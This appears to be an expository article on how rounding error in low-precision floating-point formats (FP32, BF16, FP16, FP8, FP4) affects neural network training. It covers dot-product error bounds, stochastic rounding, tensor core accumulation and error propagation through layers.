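# Finite-precision arithmetic in machine learning: how rounding error affects optimisation and numerical stability

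## Number formats, rounding and one step of training

Finite-precision arithmetic is arithmetic on numbers that a computer stores with a fixed number of digits. Most exact results need more digits than that, so the processor rounds them, replacing each with a nearby number that fits. The difference between the two numbers is the rounding error. Numerical analysts have studied rounding error since the 1940s, mainly for scientific computations that use 32 or 64 bits (binary digits) per number and are still accurate enough after losing a few of them.

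Because of neural networks, research on rounding error now deals with much shorter numbers. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights in many thousands of small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of example data. Almost all the work in a step is matrix multiplication, which chips do far faster when each entry is short. *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited Precision Stochastic Rounding* (Filip, El Arar and colleagues, 2025) lists peak rates for NVIDIA's H100 processor of 48 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers, 800 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 1,600 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Short numbers also save memory, and going from 32 to 16 bits halves the space a model takes up (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models*).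 NVIDIA's matrix units gained a 16-bit format in the Volta generation of chips, 8-bit formats in Hopper and 4-bit ones in Blackwell.

Low-precision formats round coarsely. A 16-bit number carries two or three reliable decimal digits, and a 4-bit number carries less than one. The effect of a rounding error depends on where in the training step it arises and what later operations do to it. Errors of random sign mostly cancel over a long computation, while errors biased in one direction add up. In a few places, rounding erases a quantity that training depends on and progress stops, or a number exceeds the range of its format and the run fails.

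### How a format stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. It has a sign, a significand (the digits of the number) and an exponent, which places the binary point:

$$x = \pm\, 1.d_1 d_2 d_3 \ldots \times 2^{e}$$

The first digit of the significand is always 1 for an ordinary, or normal, number, so formats gain one digit of precision by not storing it. The exponent field holds $e$ plus a fixed offset (127 in the 32-bit format FP32, 15 in the 16-bit format FP16), so the exponent needs no separate sign bit.

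The binary expansion of 0.1 never ends ($0.1 = 1.100110011\ldots \times 2^{-4}$), so every binary format has to round it. Here is how FP32 and the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, store it.

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Stored significand digits | Value in memory | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 | 01111011 | 10011001100110011001101 | 0.10000000149… | 0.0000015% |
| FP16 | 0 | 01011 | 1001100110 | 0.0999755859375 | 0.024% |
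| BF16 | 0 | 01111011 | 1001101 | 0.10009765625 | 0.098% |

Exponent bits determine a format's range and significand bits its precision, and a format with 16 bits or fewer cannot have much of both. BF16, which Google designed for machine learning, keeps all of FP32's exponent bits but has sixteen fewer significand bits. FP16 has three more significand bits than BF16 and three fewer exponent bits.

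The spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. In BF16 it is 1/128 between 1 and 2, 1 between 128 and 256, and 2 between 256 and 512, so BF16 cannot represent 257. Relative to the size of the numbers, the spacing stays nearly constant, so a single figure can describe a format's precision. This figure, the unit roundoff $u$, is half the spacing just above 1. For a format with $p$ significand digits, including the one it does not store, $u = 2^{-p}$. Rounding a number to the nearest representable one changes it by a relative amount of at most $u$ (Higham (2020), in *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?*). Many software libraries instead report "machine epsilon", which usually means the full spacing above 1, or $2u$. Published error figures sometimes differ by a factor of two only because they use different definitions.

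Most formats fill the gap between zero and the smallest normal number with equally spaced subnormal numbers. These begin with a 0 in place of the implicit 1 and have fewer significant digits the smaller they get.

| Format | Bits: sign + exponent + stored significand | Unit roundoff $u$ | Largest value | Smallest positive normal | Smallest positive subnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 + 11 + 52 | $2^{-53} \approx 1.1\times10^{-16}$ | $1.8\times10^{308}$ | $2.2\times10^{-308}$ | $4.9\times10^{-324}$ |
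| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | $2^{-24} \approx 6.0\times10^{-8}$ | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $1.2\times10^{-38}$ | $1.4\times10^{-45}$ |
| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 | $2^{-11} \approx 4.9\times10^{-4}$ | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $1.2\times10^{-38}$ | $1.1\times10^{-41}$ |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | $2^{-11} \approx 4.9\times10^{-4}$ | 65,504 | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | $2^{-8} \approx 3.9\times10^{-3}$ | $3.4\times10^{38}$ | $1.2\times10^{-38}$ | $9.2\times10^{-41}$ |
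| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 + 4 + 3 | $2^{-4} = 0.0625$ | 448 | 0.0156 | 0.00195 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 + 5 + 2 | $2^{-3} = 0.125$ | 57,344 | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ | $1.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 + 2 + 1 | $2^{-2} = 0.25$ | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

TF32 is a 19-bit format for NVIDIA's matrix units, with the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16. Some BF16 hardware replaces subnormal numbers with zero. E4M3 has no code for infinity and uses the freed bit patterns for ordinary numbers, which raises its maximum to 448. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. Nobody can train a network on those values unscaled, so the 4-bit and 8-bit formats rely on scale factors shared by groups of numbers.

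### Round to nearest and the standard model

By default, nearly all hardware uses round to nearest, which takes the closest representable number. If two are equally close, it takes the one whose last digit is even, so that halfway cases don't always round in the same direction.

Since 1985 the IEEE 754 standard has required more than a sensible rounding of stored values. It also covers operations. As Muller, in *Floating-point arithmetic*, explains, a basic operation must behave as if the processor first computed the result to infinite precision and only then rounded it. From this follows what numerical analysts call the standard model. Write $\mathrm{fl}(\cdot)$ for the computed value of an expression. For two representable numbers $a$ and $b$,

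$$\mathrm{fl}(a \;\mathrm{op}\; b) = (a \;\mathrm{op}\; b)(1+\delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u,$$

where op is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Each operation is off by a small relative amount $\delta$. The model gives a ceiling for $\delta$ but leaves its value and sign open, and that is enough to derive bounds for long computations, by following all the factors $(1+\delta)$ through the algebra.

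The model does not hold on some poorly built hardware. Higham's textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002) describes Cray supercomputers that dropped a digit too early in subtraction. On these machines, subtracting the next smaller floating-point number from a power of two gave twice the correct answer or, on one type of Cray, zero.

Even on correct hardware, the model of rounding error does not hold at the two ends of the range. Overflow happens when a result is too large for the format. In FP16, $300 \times 300 = 90{,}000$ exceeds the maximum of 65,504, so the processor returns infinity. If a later operation subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is NaN ("not a number"). Any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so one overflow can corrupt a whole network within one training step. Some 8-bit arithmetic returns the largest finite value instead, which avoids the NaN but hides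 the error.

Underflow happens at the small end of the range and is harder to notice than overflow. The FP16 product $0.0001 \times 0.0001$ should be $10^{-8}$, but this is less than half the smallest subnormal number, so it rounds to zero, a relative error of 100%. Slightly larger results lose accuracy. For example, $10^{-7}$ rounds to $1.19\times10^{-7}$, an error of 19% in a format whose unit roundoff is 0.05%. These errors arise in products, quotients and conversions from wider formats. Addition and subtraction avoid them where the hardware supports subnormal numbers, because a sum or difference in the subnormal range is always exact.

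### Absorption and stochastic rounding

An operation can satisfy the standard model and still lose a small addend entirely, which is called absorption. In BF16, the neighbours of 256.5 are 256 and 258, so 256 + 0.5 rounds to 256. The relative error is only 0.2%, about half the model's bound, but such errors can accumulate. If a program starts at 256 and adds 0.5 a thousand times, the computed total is still 256, while the exact total is 756. Each error is tiny, but they all have the same sign, which makes this an extreme case of biased rounding error. Under round to nearest, a positive addend disappears whenever it is smaller than half the spacing between representable numbers at the number it is added to.

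Stochastic rounding attacks the bias directly. If $x$ lies between the representable neighbours $x_-$ and $x_+$, the processor draws a random number and sets

$$\mathrm{SR}(x) = \begin{cases} x_+ & \text{with probability } (x-x_-)/(x_+-x_-), \\ x_- & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For 256.5 the probability of going up to 258 is 0.5/2, or one quarter. The average outcome is therefore

$$\tfrac34 \times 256 + \tfrac14 \times 258 = 256.5,$$

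which is the exact value. Most of the additions still leave the total alone, but now and then one moves it by a full 2, and the expected total after a thousand additions is 756. In 2021 Connolly, Higham and Mary, in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, proved the general statement: the errors have mean zero, and they keep mean zero whatever the earlier errors were.

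Stochastic rounding has drawbacks. A single rounding can go to the farther neighbour, so its relative error can reach almost $2u$, whereas round to nearest guarantees at most $u$. Two runs of the same program give different results unless the programmer fixes the random numbers. Filip and colleagues also show that the lack of bias depends on having enough random bits. With $r$ random bits, the average outcome is $x$ rounded to $r$ extra digits, rather than $x$ itself. One random bit is too few for 256.5, because with a single extra digit the number rounds to 256, the probability of going up becomes zero, and absorption occurs again. George Forsythe proposed stochastic rounding in 1950, but for decades hardly anyone used it. Filip and colleagues list AMD's MI300, Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's Blackwell among the chips that now support it in hardware.

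### Cancellation

Unlike absorption, which requires two numbers of very different size, cancellation happens when subtracting two that are almost equal. Suppose the exact values are 3.15 and 3.14, with a difference of 0.01. BF16 stores them as 3.15625 and 3.140625, with relative errors of 0.2% and 0.02%. Their difference in BF16 is 0.015625, which is too large by 56%. In FP16 the difference is 0.009765625, which is too small by more than 2%.

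The subtraction itself introduces no error. *Floating Point Arithmetic* proves Sterbenz's theorem that the difference of two floating-point numbers is exact whenever neither is more than twice the other, provided subnormal numbers are available. The error comes from rounding the two numbers when they were stored. Subtracting them cancels the leading digits, which were correct, and leaves a result that consists largely of the earlier rounding errors. Cancellation is therefore dangerous only when the inputs have already been rounded, as they nearly always have been in a neural network.

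### Conditioning, stability and two kinds of error

When a computed result is bad, the fault can lie with the problem or with the method. Conditioning belongs to the problem. The condition number of a function $f$ at $x$ is

$$\kappa = \left|\frac{x f'(x)}{f(x)}\right|,$$

and it tells by what factor a small relative change of the input grows on its way to the output. No algorithm can lower it. Stability belongs to the algorithm, as Higham (2020), in *What is Numerical Stability?*, stresses: a stable algorithm adds little error beyond what the conditioning makes unavoidable.

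Two measures of error go with this distinction. Forward error is the relative distance between the computed result and the exact one. Backward error is the smallest relative change to the input that would make the computed result exactly right. An algorithm with a small backward error gives the exact answer for a slightly different input, which is about the best one can expect, since the input usually has rounding errors of its own. As a rule of thumb, the forward error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error (Higham, 2020, *What Is Backward Error?*).

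Computing $\log(1.000001)$ in FP32 illustrates all four notions. The nearest FP32 number to the input is about 1.00000095, and its exact logarithm is $9.54\times10^{-7}$, while the right answer is $1.00\times10^{-6}$. The forward error is therefore 4.6%. The backward error is under $5\times10^{-8}$, less than one unit roundoff, which is what a stable algorithm should achieve. The forward error is large because the problem is ill-conditioned near 1, where the logarithm's condition number, $1/|\log x|$, is large. Here it is about a million.

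Suppose instead that the input is $x = 10^{-6}$ and we want $\log(1+x)$. Adding 1 and taking the logarithm involves the same arithmetic and gives the same $9.54\times10^{-7}$, but the condition number is now about 1, because a small relative change in $x$ changes the answer by about the same proportion. The method is unstable, since the computed result is exact only for an input that differs from $x$ by 4.6%, about 780,000 times the unit roundoff. Most of the digits of $x$ are lost when the sum is rounded. Mathematical libraries provide a function, usually called log1p, that avoids the addition and is accurate to nearly full precision. Rewriting the formula is often enough to fix an unstable method, whereas an ill-conditioned problem requires more digits or has to be replaced by a different problem.

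### One training step

Hao and colleagues reduce a training step to three lines. With weights $\theta$, a batch of inputs $x$ with targets $y$, and a loss $L$ that measures how far the network's output $f_\theta(x)$ is from the targets,

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x), y), \qquad s_t = S(s_{t-1}, g_t), \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, s_t.$$

The gradient $g_t$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The optimiser $S$ turns the gradient into a direction $s_t$, often using stored information from earlier gradients, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move in that direction.

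The computation runs in four stages. In the first, the forward pass, the batch goes through the network layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its input matrix $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $Y = XW$, then applies a simple nonlinear function. The computer stores the intermediate results, called activations, for later. The second stage computes the loss. A language model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token.

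The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the first layer. Each layer receives the gradient $G$ of the loss with respect to its output $Y$ and computes two more matrix products. The product $X^{\mathsf T}G$ is the gradient for the layer's weights, and $GW^{\mathsf T}$ is the gradient passed to the previous layer. An error in $G$ enters both products and propagates through the second to all earlier layers.

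The optimiser comes last. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in its plain form subtracts the gradient itself:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t.$$

Adam, the standard choice for language models along with its close variants, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2,$$

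$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

Adam computes the squares, roots and quotients separately for each weight. Common settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. The hatted quantities correct for both averages starting at zero. Because Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, a weight with a constant gradient moves by about $\eta$ per step, however large or small that gradient is. This is not true of SGD. The difference matters for rounding because, under Adam, the learning rate largely determines how big an update is relative to the weight.

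Training on fast 16-bit hardware usually uses mixed precision, with a short format for most matrix products and FP32 for selected quantities. Details vary between systems, but a typical step rounds values as follows.

| Part of the step | What happens to the numbers | Formats |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The hardware rounds the FP32 master weights to a short working copy | FP32 → BF16 or FP16 |
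| Forward matrix products | It multiplies short numbers, adds the products in an FP32 accumulator and rounds each finished sum | BF16 or FP16 in, FP32 inside, BF16 or FP16 out |
| Softmax and loss | It widens the logits, which is exact, and rounds each operation to FP32 | FP32 |
| Backward matrix products | It proceeds as in the forward pass and rounds activation gradients for the next layer | BF16 or FP16 in, FP32 inside, mostly BF16 or FP16 out |
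| Optimiser update | It widens the gradients and updates $m$, $v$ and the master weights | FP32 |

The multiplications in the second and fourth rows cause almost no error. The product of two BF16 significands has at most 16 bits, the product of two FP16 significands has at most 22, and FP32 holds 24. FP32 can therefore represent every FP16 product exactly, as well as every BF16 product within its normal range. The errors arise when the hardware rounds the operands before multiplying, adds the products, and rounds the sum.

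The last row stays in FP32 because 16-bit formats lack the range or precision it needs. In FP16, the square of a 0.0001 gradient rounds to zero, and so does Adam's $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, which leaves a division by zero. BF16 has enough range but too few digits. The BF16 values on either side of $\beta_2 = 0.999$ are 0.99609375 and 1, so $\beta_2$ rounds to 1 and old squared gradients would never decay from the average $v$. The master weights are in FP32 because many updates would be too small to change a 16-bit weight.

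FP16 runs usually add loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a constant factor to keep small gradients from underflowing. Training in FP8 or FP4 follows the same steps but uses even fewer bits for the operands of many matrix products, with shared scale factors to keep them in range. In all these variants, each entry of a matrix product is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms, so most of the additions in a step happen in the accumulators.

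## Rounding error in sums and matrix products

Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, which multiplies $n$ pairs of numbers and adds the products. The standard model of floating-point arithmetic gives a bound on the rounding error that can build up in this calculation.

### The worst case

Croci, Fasi and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic rounding*, work through a sum of three products. If the processor adds from left to right, the computed value is

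$$\hat s = \big((x_1y_1(1+\delta_1) + x_2y_2(1+\delta_2))(1+\delta_3) + x_3y_3(1+\delta_4)\big)(1+\delta_5).$$

After multiplying out, $x_1y_1$ has three factors of the form $1+\delta$, while $x_3y_3$ has only two because it joins the sum later. In a sum of $n$ products the first one collects $n$ factors, one from its own multiplication and $n-1$ from the additions. As long as $nu<1$, a product of $n$ such factors differs from 1 by at most $nu/(1-nu)$. The error of the whole dot product therefore satisfies

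$$|\hat s - s| \le \frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i y_i|.$$

Dividing both sides by $|s|$ gives the relative error. The ratio $\sum|x_iy_i|/|s|$ is the condition number of the dot product. It equals 1 when all the products have the same sign and becomes large when they nearly cancel.

Once $nu$ reaches 1, the bound no longer guarantees even one correct digit. Connolly and colleagues point out that this happens beyond 256 terms in BF16 and 2,048 in FP16.

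A running sum of ones shows that the limit can correspond to a real loss of accuracy. In BF16, every total up to 256 is exact. Adding another one gives 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds to 256, so the total stays at 256. The total stops growing at 2,048 in FP16 and at 16,777,216 in FP32. In each format, the stopping point is $1/u$, where $nu=1$. After 4,096 ones, the BF16 total is 94% too low and the FP16 total is 50% too low, while the FP32 total is exact.

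The rounding error in most sums is much smaller than the worst-case bound. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, computed FP16 dot products of random numbers between 0 and 1. At about a thousand terms, the bound guaranteed no correct digits, but the error was only around 1%.

### When the errors cancel

The worst case needs every rounding error to have its full size and the same sign. If the signs are random, the total error behaves like a random walk, and after $n$ steps of size $u$ it has typically moved by about $\sqrt n\,u$. The numerical analyst James Wilkinson used this as a rule of thumb. Higham and Mary turned it into a theorem, assuming that the rounding errors are independent random variables with mean zero and size at most $u$. For any constant $\lambda>0$, to first order in $u$,

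$$|\hat s - s| \le \lambda\sqrt n\,u \sum_{i=1}^n |x_i y_i|$$

with a probability of at least about $1-2n\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. For 4,096 terms in FP16, $\lambda=6$ gives a bound of about 0.2 that fails at most 0.013% of the time, whereas the worst-case analysis gives no guarantee at all. Even this is cautious. In 5,000 FP32 dot products of random numbers between 0 and 1, the bound with $\lambda=1$ failed once.

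The independence assumption is doubtful because each rounding error depends on a running total that contains the earlier errors. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (Ipsen and Zhou, 2019) proves a bound of the same order without assuming independence. It assumes only that each error averages zero, whatever the earlier errors were.

Round to nearest can violate even this weaker condition. Suppose a program repeatedly adds 5 to a BF16 sum. Between 512 and 1,024 the spacing is 4, so 517 rounds to 516, 521 rounds to 520, and every addition loses 1. Between 1,024 and 2,048 the spacing is 8, so 1,029 rounds to 1,032 and every addition gains 3. The error is constant within each interval, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. When Higham and Mary took dot products of constant vectors, the error grew in proportion to $n$.

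Long sums of positive numbers also violate the condition, because absorption makes the errors mostly negative once the total is large. For products of random numbers between 0 and 1, this began at around a million terms in FP32 and ten thousand in FP16.

Rounding error tends to be smaller when the terms of a sum have mixed signs. With random numbers between −1 and 1, the error relative to $\sum|x_iy_i|$ did not grow with $n$. The terms offset each other, which keeps the running total small, and each rounding error is proportional to that total. Higham and Mary's *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels with Random Data* proves much smaller bounds for data whose mean is zero or close to it. Many sums in a neural network are of this kind, but some sums in low-precision attention have a clear bias.

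A small bias in the rounding errors matters more as a sum gets longer. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Bhola and Duraisamy, 2024) derives a bound with one term for the spread of the rounding errors, which grows like $\sqrt n$, and one for their mean, which grows like $n$. If the mean is a hundredth of the standard deviation, the bias hardly matters in a sum of 100 numbers, but in a sum of 10,000 it is as large as the random part.

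Stochastic rounding meets the zero-mean condition for any data, so the $\sqrt n\,u$ bound always holds with $2u$ in place of $u$. In the experiments of Connolly and colleagues, its error stayed within the bound for constant vectors and for long positive sums. On data of mixed sign, where round to nearest was already accurate, stochastic rounding was slightly less accurate. Summing 4,096 ones in BF16 with stochastic rounding gives an expected total of 4,096, with a typical error of about 200, or 5%.

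Filip and colleagues prove a bound proportional to $\sqrt n\,u + 2^{-r}nu$ for hardware that draws only $r$ random bits. The second term comes from the remaining bias. They suggest choosing $r$ as half of $\log_2 n$, rounded up, which gives 6 bits for 4,096 terms. But several chips that offer stochastic rounding, including AMD's MI300 and NVIDIA's Blackwell, apply it when they convert a finished FP32 number to a shorter format, not to the additions inside their matrix units.

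### Shorter chains and wider accumulators

The factor $n$ in the worst-case bound comes from the number of roundings a term can pass through, which a different order of addition can reduce. Pairwise summation adds neighbouring terms, then adds the resulting sums in pairs until one number is left, so each term goes through only $\log_2 n$ additions. Blocked summation adds up blocks of $b$ terms separately and then adds the block totals, so a term goes through at most about $b+n/b$ additions. This number is smallest when $b$ is near $\sqrt n$. An accumulator with a smaller unit roundoff also reduces the bound, without changing the order of addition.

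| Method for 4,096 terms | Most additions per term | Worst-case error, first order | Computed sum of 4,096 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running sum in BF16 | 4,095 | no guarantee | 256 |
| Blocks of 64 in BF16 | 126 | 49% | 4,096 |
| Pairwise in BF16 | 12 | 4.7% | 4,096 |
| One running sum in FP32 | 4,095 | 0.024% | 4,096 |

Mathematical libraries often use such methods internally. Higham and Mary note that the textbook bounds can then overestimate the error by a factor of up to $n$. The order of addition also affects whether two runs give identical results. Compensated summation, a third remedy, stores the digits lost to rounding in a second variable, and some training systems use it for weight updates.

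A wide accumulator is useful even when the inputs have low precision, because errors in the inputs do not build up along the sum. Rounding every $x_i$ and $y_i$ to a format with unit roundoff $u$ changes the dot product by at most about $2u\sum|x_iy_i|$, whatever $n$ is. If these errors are independent with mean zero, they mostly cancel. Ipsen and Zhou's formula then gives a relative error below 0.04% with 99% probability when the inputs of 4,096 equal products are rounded to BF16, although the worst case is 0.8%. The worst-case error from additions in an FP32 accumulator exceeds 0.8% only beyond about 130,000 terms.

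### How matrix units add

Matrix hardware follows this design, with short inputs and a wider accumulator, but its additions are cruder than those of standard FP32 arithmetic. A tensor core, NVIDIA's matrix unit, multiplies several pairs of inputs exactly and adds all the products to the running total in one operation. To do this addition, it finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total, then shifts the other significands right to align their binary points. It keeps a fixed number of bits after the point and drops the rest, then adds the numbers and truncates the sum to fit the output format. Correct rounding after every addition, as IEEE 754 requires, would need extra circuitry at each step.

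Tensor cores do not record whether the digits they drop were nonzero, as an ordinary adder does in order to round correctly. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025), a formal model of three generations of tensor cores, gives the example of $2-2^{-40}$. Correct rounding towards zero would produce the next representable number below 2, but the tensor cores of the Volta and Turing generations return 2.

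Manufacturers rarely document this arithmetic, so researchers infer it from outputs. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) tested eleven NVIDIA processors. They gave each one inputs whose result reveals a single design choice, built a software model from the results, and compared the model's outputs with the chip's on up to ten million random inputs. When the outputs differed, they corrected the model and repeated the comparison. For FP32 output, they found the following.

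| Processor | Input format | Products added at once | Digits kept after the binary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | FP16 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | FP16, BF16 | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | FP16, BF16 | 16 | 25 |
| L40S | FP8 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | FP8 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | FP8 | 32 | 25 |

*Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the FP16 arithmetic of the A100's generation and also finds that the hardware adds terms in groups and truncates them during alignment. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the modelling to three generations of AMD processors, from the MI100 to the MI300X.

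On the V100, a sum of products can depend on how each product is factored. Khattak and Mikaitis added two products, each equal to $2^{-23}$, to a third equal to 2.25. The small products contributed to the result when the 2.25 came from $1.5\times1.5$, giving $2.25+2^{-22}$, but were lost when it came from $1\times2.25$. This happens because the chip does not normalise a product before aligning it, so the exponent it uses depends on the two factors as well as on their product.

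Truncation is biased because it always moves a number towards zero. If all the products are positive, every error is negative. With 25 digits after the point, this bias hardly matters. For 4,096 products of 16-bit numbers on an H100, the total truncation error is less than 0.02% of $\sum|x_iy_i|$, far less than the worst-case error from rounding the inputs to BF16. With 13 digits, truncation is about four thousand times coarser.

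### The narrow accumulator in FP8 training

DeepSeek encountered this limit when it trained its V3 language model in FP8 on NVIDIA's H800, a chip of the same Hopper generation as the H100. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), FP8 products on the H800 accumulate with only around 14 bits of precision, which matches the 13 bits after the point that Khattak and Mikaitis later measured on the H100. In the report's preliminary test with two random matrices and $n=4{,}096$, the maximum relative error was nearly 2%.

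Sums whose terms all have the same sign can be less accurate. For example, the exact sum of 4,096 products of $1.125\times1.25=1.40625$ is 5,760. Once the running total passes 2,048, the last digit the hardware keeps is worth 1/4, so it cuts each new product to 1.25. Past 4,096, the last digit is worth 1/2, and each product is cut to 1. Under the measured rules for the H100, the final total is 5,080, which is 12% too low.

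DeepSeek reduces this error by summing in blocks with two accumulators. After every 128 products, the program copies the partial sum out of the tensor core and adds it to an FP32 total in the chip's general-purpose units. The narrow accumulator then restarts from zero, so its total stays too small to round off many digits of the next products. In the example, each block of 128 gives exactly 180, and the 32 blocks add up to exactly 5,760.

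The copying takes time, but one group of threads can copy while another runs operations on the tensor core. DeepSeek found 128 to be the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without substantial overhead. The general-purpose units also multiply each partial sum by the scale factors of its FP8 inputs at this point, so both steps need only one transfer.

DeepSeek tested FP8 training on two smaller models, each with about a trillion tokens, and the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. That comparison covers DeepSeek's whole FP8 method, including its fine-grained scaling, so it does not show how much the accumulator fix contributed. The evidence for the fix itself comes from the error in single matrix products.

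DeepSeek called its method a compromise and asked chip makers for more precise accumulation, a request it repeated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Blackwell, provides this. On the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, Khattak and Mikaitis found that accumulation keeps 25 digits after the point for FP8 inputs, as many as for 16-bit inputs. Both GPUs compute the sum of 5,760 exactly without promotion to FP32.

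Programs on the H100 can also get the extra digits with a different instruction that converts the FP8 inputs to FP16 and sends them to the FP16 circuits, but this loses the doubled peak speed that is the main reason to compute in FP8. Blackwell still truncates, but for a few thousand terms the loss is again below 0.02%. Rounding a number to FP8 in the E4M3 format can change it by up to 6%, so on these chips rounding the inputs is by far the larger source of error.

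## How error passes through the layers and the gradient

The rounded result of a dot product becomes an input to the next layer, which may shrink or magnify its error. The backward pass reuses many of the same rounded numbers. The error in the output and the gradient therefore depends on the weights as well as the number format.

### Two layers in a row

For a single input, written as a column $h_0$, layer $i$ of a simple network multiplies by a weight matrix and applies an activation function $\phi$ to each entry:

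$$v_i = W_i h_{i-1}, \qquad h_i = \phi(v_i).$$

Suppose the first layer should output 1 and 1, but rounding changes these to 1.004 and 0.996, errors about the size of BF16's unit roundoff. A neuron in the second layer computes 5 times the first number minus 4 times the second. The result should be 1 but is 1.036, so the error has grown from 0.4% to 3.6%. This factor of nine is the condition number of the dot product, $(5+4)/1$. If a neuron in the third layer has the same condition number, and its inputs are each off by 3.6% in directions that again make the errors add, its output is off by 32%.

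The activation function has a condition number too. ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, has condition number 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. It therefore erases the error in a negative input, unless that error is large enough to change the input's sign. The S-shaped function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so its condition number falls from 1 near zero to 0.03 at an input of 3.

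El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, combine these effects in one recurrence. Let $e_i$ be the largest relative error in the output of layer $i$, and let $k_i$ be the largest product of the two condition numbers in that layer. Rounding in the matrix product has the same effect as a relative change of at most $w_i$ in the weights, and evaluating the activation adds an error of at most $a_i$. To first order,

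$$e_i \le k_i\,(w_i + e_{i-1}) + a_i.$$

For two layers and an exact input this gives

$$e_2 \le k_2k_1w_1 + k_2a_1 + k_2w_2 + a_2.$$

In a deeper network, each layer's error is multiplied by the condition numbers of all later layers. The resulting error bound is usually pessimistic. A dot product close to zero has a huge condition number but contributes little to the next layer. The recurrence doesn't account for this because it carries forward only the largest relative error.

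### Backward error of a whole network

Backward error analysis separates rounding errors from their magnification. In *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) calculate how much the weights would have to change for the computed output to be exact.

The method first moves the error of the activation function back to its input. If the computed activation is within a relative distance $qu$ of the exact one, an input change of relative size $qu/\kappa_\phi$ would have had the same effect, where $\kappa_\phi$ is the activation's condition number. Adding the $n$ roundings of the dot product gives, to first order,

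$$\hat h = \phi\big((W+\Delta W)h\big), \qquad |\Delta W| \le \Big(n + \frac{q}{\kappa_\phi}\Big)u\,|W|.$$

The second layer takes the first layer's computed output as its input, so the same formula applies again:

$$\hat h_2 = \phi\big((W_2+\Delta W_2)\,\phi((W_1+\Delta W_1)h_0)\big).$$

The bound on each $\Delta W_i$ depends only on the width and activation of its own layer. At any depth, the network's computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. Any magnification of the error in the output is due to the network's condition number with respect to its weights and input.

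Beuzeville and colleagues prove four versions of the bound. The last column below gives the value of each for a tanh layer with 500 inputs, using $\kappa_\phi=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $q=2$, the value of $q$ they found in their experiments.

| Assumptions | Relative change of the weights, to first order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model | $(n+q/\kappa_\phi)\,u$ | $502\,u$ |
| Errors in the matrix product are random with mean zero | $(\lambda\sqrt n+q/\kappa_\phi)\,u$ | $24\,u$ |
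| Activation errors are random with mean zero too | $\lambda\sqrt{n+q^2/\kappa_\phi^2}\;u$ | $22\,u$ |
| Matrix-product errors and weights are random with mean zero | $(c+q/\kappa_\phi)\,u$, with $c\approx2.5$ | $4.5\,u$ |

In BF16, $502u$ is almost 200%, so the worst-case bound is useless, while $4.5u$ is 1.8%. The choice $\lambda=1$ is based on experimental results, not on the theorem's guarantee. For a network with 897,000 weights, the second and third bounds hold with 99% probability only if $\lambda$ is about 6.2. This raises the third bound to about $139u$, which is still well below the worst case.

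The experiments compared networks run in FP32 with FP64 results, which were treated as exact. Finding a classifier's true backward error would amount to finding an optimal adversarial attack, the smallest change that alters its answer, so the team solved a linearised version of the problem. For single layers with random positive weights, the third bound matched the observed error almost exactly. For weights with mean zero, it overestimated the error too much, and the fourth bound was closer.

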